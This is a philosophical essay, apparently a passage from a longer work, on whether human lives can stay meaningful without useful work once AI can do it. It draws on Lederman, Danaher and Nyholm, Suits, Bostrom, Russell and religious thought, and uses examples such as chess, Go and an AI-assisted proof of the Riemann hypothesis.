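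Pessimists who say a life needs useful work to have meaning could be talking about every human being, most people, or only people who built their lives around work before machines took it over. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has been tempted by the first and strongest version of the claim. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, he describes weekly "fits of dread" at the thought that everyone may lose their job, but he argues that this version is wrong.

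### Being replaceable and not being needed

Most people would agree that contributing matters. Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, compares a scientist who cures a rare disease with the same scientist working just as hard on a question that interests no one. Curing the disease seems to improve her own life as well as her patients' lives.

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog list contribution as one of four goods that jobs provide besides money, along with excellence, community and recognition. A job can provide some of these without the rest. A gravedigger does something society needs but may have no colleagues and get little thanks. Gheaus and Herzog think jobs matter so much for these goods mainly because most people have little time to find them anywhere else. They add that a basic income would weaken the case for providing the goods through jobs,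 since people could then afford to stop working.

That is a good answer for someone who has lost a job, but a poor answer to the pessimist. If software can do an accountant's paid work, it can do his voluntary work too. More free time may help him find a choir, but it won't make anyone need his bookkeeping. *Good Work*, a philosophical paper that criticises Gheaus and Herzog, treats contribution as more than just one of four goods, because many people want part of their lives to be about the good of others. The Canadian philosopher Jeff Noonan goes further, writing that "needing to be needed makes life meaningful", even if machines could replace our hands and minds.

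An obvious reply is that almost everyone is replaceable today. Suppose a hospital ward needs ten nurses and twelve qualified nurses live nearby. If any one of the ten resigns, one of the other two can take her place, and the patients are no worse off. Dietz defines a contribution as an achievement that makes the world better than it would otherwise have been. By that standard none of the ten contributes anything, which is hard to believe.

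The nurses do contribute, because the ward needs ten of the twelve, though no particular one. If three of them stayed at home, patients would suffer. If machines could do all the nursing, all twelve could stay at home and no patient would notice. Other people can replace ordinary workers, but they would have to give up something else to do so. Becoming unnecessary, as the accountant has, is a much bigger change than being replaceable.

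Dietz illustrates this with Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push a boulder uphill forever. Suppose the gods decide to use the boulder for a temple and send Heracles to help. Sisyphus's labour now seems to have a point. But Heracles could push the boulder up so easily that Sisyphus doesn't even save him any effort.

The story leaves out the possibility that Heracles has other boulders to move, in which case Sisyphus saves him a little time. Similarly, in Restrepo's model, people keep adding to output after machines can do everything, because an hour of human nursing frees computing power for something else. The premise that human effort would contribute nothing is therefore too strong, at least while computing power is scarce enough to be worth saving.

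But the contribution could become tiny if everyone is already rich, because extra goods would do little for anyone. In the earlier example with 1,000 times more compute, a worker adds £30,000 a year to an economy that produces about £30 million per person. That is like adding £60 to an income of £60,000. Dietz similarly argues, about progress in general, that doubling an income of $500 a year gives a person far more control over her life than adding $500 to an income of $100,000.

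### Care and friendship

Some contributions depend on who makes them. When a widow asks her husband's oldest friend to speak at the funeral, part of what she wants is for that particular person to do it. AI might write a more eloquent speech, but it can't replace a friend who knew her husband for forty years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom challenges even this in *Deep Utopia* (2024). As Lederman summarises the argument, a robot might be better than a parent at teaching a child to read, and it would never lose its temper. A parent who insisted on teaching the child herself would then be putting her own wish to be useful ahead of the child. Lederman doubts that this argument applies to all care, because many of the needs are small and the value of people helping each other may outweigh their doing it somewhat worse than a robot.

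Whether people should leave a task to a machine that does it better seems to depend on how much is at stake. If a robot surgeon halved a child's risk of dying, her father should leave the operation to it. If a robot read bedtime stories with better voices, he could reasonably keep reading them himself, since the child would lose very little and gain an evening with him. Parents already make this kind of choice when they bake a birthday cake instead of buying a better one.

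Friendship and care won't give everybody a meaningful life without work. Some people have no family and few friends, and others may come to prefer a machine's company. Collier warns that relationships could also become a contest for favour. But friendship is available to far more people than satisfying jobs are, and a friend is harder to replace than a worker in almost any occupation.

### Achievement at work

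A person who helps nobody might still achieve something difficult. The legal philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of jobs, which he thinks are bad for most people most of the time. But in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), he worries that the technology that would end them could also break the link between what people do and what happens in the world.

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) judge workers' achievements by four things: how valuable the result is, how far the worker caused it, how much time and effort she put in, and whether she chose to do it. A lottery winner hasn't achieved her wealth, because buying a ticket is only a small and lucky part of its cause.

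Automation can reduce the first three of these even for people who keep their jobs. An algorithm plans an Amazon warehouse worker's route, so he has no say in how to do the job. A worker who maintains a robot in a car factory contributes to the cars only indirectly. People who plan and supervise keep the most, but the designers of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, didn't choose or foresee its winning moves. Danaher and Nyholm call what workers lose an "achievement gap".

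The road-crew comparison is unfair to road crews, who may take great pride in a tour that runs smoothly. Danaher and Nyholm partly concede this when they suggest giving more credit to teams. They also suggest leaving room for a human touch, such as hand-carved decoration on machine-made furniture, and stressing other rewards of work, such as mastering skills. Finally, they suggest that people look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family projects, but they admit that automation could create the same gaps there.

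### Chess and the Riemann hypothesis

Games are where people have lived longest with machines that outperform them. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and Lederman writes that chess is more popular now than ever. Club players who were never going to beat Kasparov lost nothing when a computer did. But Jason Polak, commenting on the essay, thinks computers have made the world championship duller because players now prepare so much with them.

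The best players of a game have more to lose than others when AI surpasses them. Lee Sedol, who won 18 world titles at Go, lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, saying that he could no longer be at the top even if he became number one. Danaher and Nyholm think his titles still count as achievements because they reveal excellence, even though winning at Go does the world neither good nor harm. His past games are as brilliant as they were before AlphaGo, but he lost the chance to be the best player of any kind, human or machine, which was an ambition only a handful of people ever had.

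Nobody needs the result of a chess game, but mathematicians badly wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

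Alpöge achieved a great deal by Danaher and Nyholm's four standards. The result is extremely valuable, and guiding the approach took a mathematician's judgment rather than luck. But he says Claude was far ahead of him near the end, and a later model may need no guidance. A person who typed in the question would then contribute about as much as the lottery winner did by buying a ticket.

After a machine proves a theorem, people can still achieve something by working out why it is true. The first version of the machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need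 about 590 days to read it. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Even that version is far too long to show at a glance why the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can know that a theorem is true long before they understand it, and each of them has to reach that understanding herself.

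Lederman thinks such understanding is good in itself, whoever reaches it first. He also argues that being first matters less than it seems. If historians learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think less of Fleming's life, because he still relieved so much suffering.

The example is a good argument against the value of priority, but it also partly supports the pessimist. Fleming's life went well because people needed penicillin and he provided it. If a machine had already provided it, he would have had only an understanding of it. Lederman finds little consolation in that for himself, since universities trained him to produce knowledge and not just to acquire it.

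### A life of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts the less efficient method of using clubs, as the rules require, because otherwise there would be no golf. By this definition, climbing a mountain on foot is also a game if a helicopter could land on the summit. Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects", since it sounds odd to call a polar expedition a game.

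Even if machines take over every task whose value lies in the result, human effort could still achieve something, because some projects require a person to do them herself. If her project is to climb a mountain on foot, a helicopter can't do it for her.

Danaher and Nyholm challenge this view by arguing that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. An office worker who typed with her elbows would deserve no credit for it. But a golfer's obstacles are different, because the rules of golf have evolved to reward skill, and other players understand and share them. A good game needs obstacles worth overcoming. Designing them takes some ingenuity, and machines could help with that as well.

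Suits doubted that people would be satisfied with such a life. He imagined a world where machines meet every need, so people build houses or do science only as a game. In the dialogue, which Dietz quotes, the character Skepticus objects that people want to do these things for a purpose, "not just for the hell of it". Another character, the Grasshopper, then imagines that many people decide their lives aren't worth living if they are only playing. They persuade themselves that houses made by people are better than houses made by computers, and eventually ban the computers.

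People could switch off some machines to make themselves useful again. Dietz thinks this would be misguided, even if contributing is an important part of a good life. It would be like a firefighter hoping for fires. Fighting fires is worthwhile because people need rescuing, so a firefighter who cares about them should be glad when nobody needs it. Lederman makes the same point by asking what could be more narcissistic than regretting the end of other people's suffering because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

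This objection shows that we shouldn't preserve suffering to give people a purpose, but people may still lose something when the suffering ends. A retired firefighter, for example, can be glad that there are no more fires and still miss being needed.

Danaher is more enthusiastic about games than Suits was. In a 2016 talk on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, he suggested that young people's retreat from work into video games might be something to welcome rather than lament. He noted that self-reported happiness among people in their twenties and early thirties had risen from the low to the high 80s per cent since 2000. But Skepticus's complaint was not about happiness, and those young people still lived among others who needed their help.

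### When even leisure loses its point

Suits's imaginary people could still exercise to get fit or study to learn a language. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what would happen if technology took away those reasons too. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs to work for a living, from deep redundancy, in which effort in people's free time also becomes unnecessary. A pill could make you as fit as running does, and a safe brain implant could teach you Italian overnight. You could still take evening classes, but only because you preferred to learn that way.

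No such pill or implant exists, and shallow redundancy could last a very long time before anyone invents one. Deep redundancy is still the hardest test of the idea that people can live well without being useful. Bostrom lists five sources of value that could remain even then.

| Source of value | Example |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | Feeling far better than people usually feel now |
| Rich experience | Giving full attention to music or a beautiful proof |
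| Activity for its own sake | Dancing with friends |
| Artificial purpose | Climbing a mountain without a machine's help |
| Ties to other people and their traditions | Keeping a promise in person |

Pleasure and rich experience need no effort, so losing useful work doesn't threaten them. The machines that replace human workers could even improve them, perhaps by composing better music than people ever have. Pessimists are unlikely to find this comforting, because someone who only enjoyed things would be merely a spectator.

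Ties to other people do more to answer them. If a grandmother wants her grandson to learn her native language so that they can talk, the implant would be fine. If she wants him to make the effort because it shows that he cares, he has to study the language himself. His purpose then differs from a game he invented to fill time, because she wants something that only he can give. People could therefore keep giving one another real reasons to act, even if machines could supply everything else.

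### Idleness, worship and the dignity of work

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that people overrated work. In his essay *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), he mocked the idea that a butcher and a baker are praiseworthy for providing food while the person who enjoys eating it is merely frivolous. Useful work must eventually lead to something people value for its own sake, so contributing to others cannot be the only good thing in life.

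Russell's argument shows that contribution can't be the whole of a good life. A pessimist can accept that and still hold that a life without any contribution lacks something essential. Russell didn't address such a life. He proposed a four-hour working day, not the end of work, and he expected people to spend their leisure on painting and science, some of which would have public value.

Many religious thinkers see work as more than a means to leisure. In *A World without Work* (2018), the Christian essayists McMullen, Meilaender and colleagues start from Genesis, where God gives Adam a garden to tend before the Fall. On this reading, work belongs to human life as God intended it, and only the drudgery is a punishment. Pope John Paul II made a related argument in his encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981). He wrote that work exists for people rather than the other way round, and that by working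 a person fulfils himself and becomes "more a human being".

The young Karl Marx also thought that people realise their nature through work, but AI threatens his account more than John Paul II's. Lederman explains that in Marx's 1844 notebooks, people come to recognise others in themselves by producing what those others need. If machines meet every need, that process stops. John Paul II put more weight on how work changes the worker. If tending a garden makes someone patient and attentive, it still does when a robot could grow better vegetables. His view therefore gives a strong reason to keep some form of work available, but no reason to think that a better machine makes the work worthless.

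Pope Leo XIV has carried this concern into the debate about AI. When he explained his choice of name in 2025, he cited Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical defended factory workers, and said that AI poses new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026). In the Catholic tradition he continues, work expresses a person's dignity but doesn't create it, so someone who can't work has just as much dignity as anyone else.

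Religion also offers activities that nobody can hand over to a machine. A believer who had a machine pray in her place wouldn't have prayed. The scriptures in which Adam tends a garden also command a weekly day without work, and monks and nuns have long given up ordinary careers for prayer, though they have usually done some manual labour too. Such activities give believers an answer to the pessimist, and give secular readers an example of an activity whose point is that a particular person does it.

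### Everyone, most people, or people caught in the change

The claim that every fulfilling life needs useful work is hard to defend in the case of a severely disabled woman who will never hold a job or win a contest but whose family loves her. A pessimist could insist that her life can't be fulfilling, which few people would accept. Or he could say that she contributes by giving her family joy and someone to love. But AI can't take away that kind of contribution, and other people can make it too.

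A pessimist could make the weaker claim that most people would fail to find purpose in friendship, worship, learning or games. Polak thinks it "rather hopeless" for most people to find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics are probably worse at this than others, because they love their jobs. Another reader, who had been retired for four years, wrote that he filled his days with films, books and video games, didn't look for meaning, and was happy.

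Blog comments can't settle the question, and the better evidence on retirees covers people who had already had careers. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), by the economist Daniel Susskind, disputes that work and meaning are as closely tied as people assume. Susskind suggests that people find meaning in whatever takes up most of their time, which for now is their jobs, and that a generation that grew up without jobs might find it elsewhere. Nobody has seen such a generation, so both Polak and Susskind are guessing, and the claim about most people remains unproven.

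The claim about people who live through the change has much better support. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that life offers many other sources of meaning, some of them better than jobs. But people can't simply switch to them, because the commitments they build up over decades shape what they are able to care about. If self-driving lorries replaced truckers within a few years, a man who had driven for thirty years and thought of himself as a trucker might agree that gardening and choral singing are worthwhile but still not find them meaningful himself.

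Other losses would make this harder. Scripter cites the philosophers Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, who argue that employers provide the organisation and equipment people need to contribute much. A paramedic without an ambulance service can do little more than a passer-by who knows first aid. Displaced workers would also live among people who still had jobs and who judged them by the old standards.

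This version of pessimism requires only that some people have made work central to their lives and can't easily replace it, not that everybody needs useful work. Jacobs's survey suggests that this is common, since a third of workers valued the work itself above pay, company or status. But most retirees stay about as satisfied as they were before, so losing an occupation isn't enough to ruin a life. Retirees, though, usually know years ahead that they will stop working, and their occupation still exists after they leave, so a retired trucker can still talk to truckers.

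Lederman compares the loss of work to the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's family lives. Young people there no longer learn the dialects' words for every stage of preparing a chestnut, and they don't miss them. Older people grieve for the old way of life, but they don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. The end of work could likewise be good overall and still be a loss to the people who remember working.

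How many people suffer such a loss depends on how quickly machines replace their work. If machines replaced translators over twenty years, a 45-year-old translator could finish her career while fewer young people trained for it. If they took five years, she would be 50, with perhaps thirty-five years ahead of her and no use for the skill she had spent her career building. Slower change would spare her but leave beginners with fewer openings, though they would have had less time to build their lives around the work.
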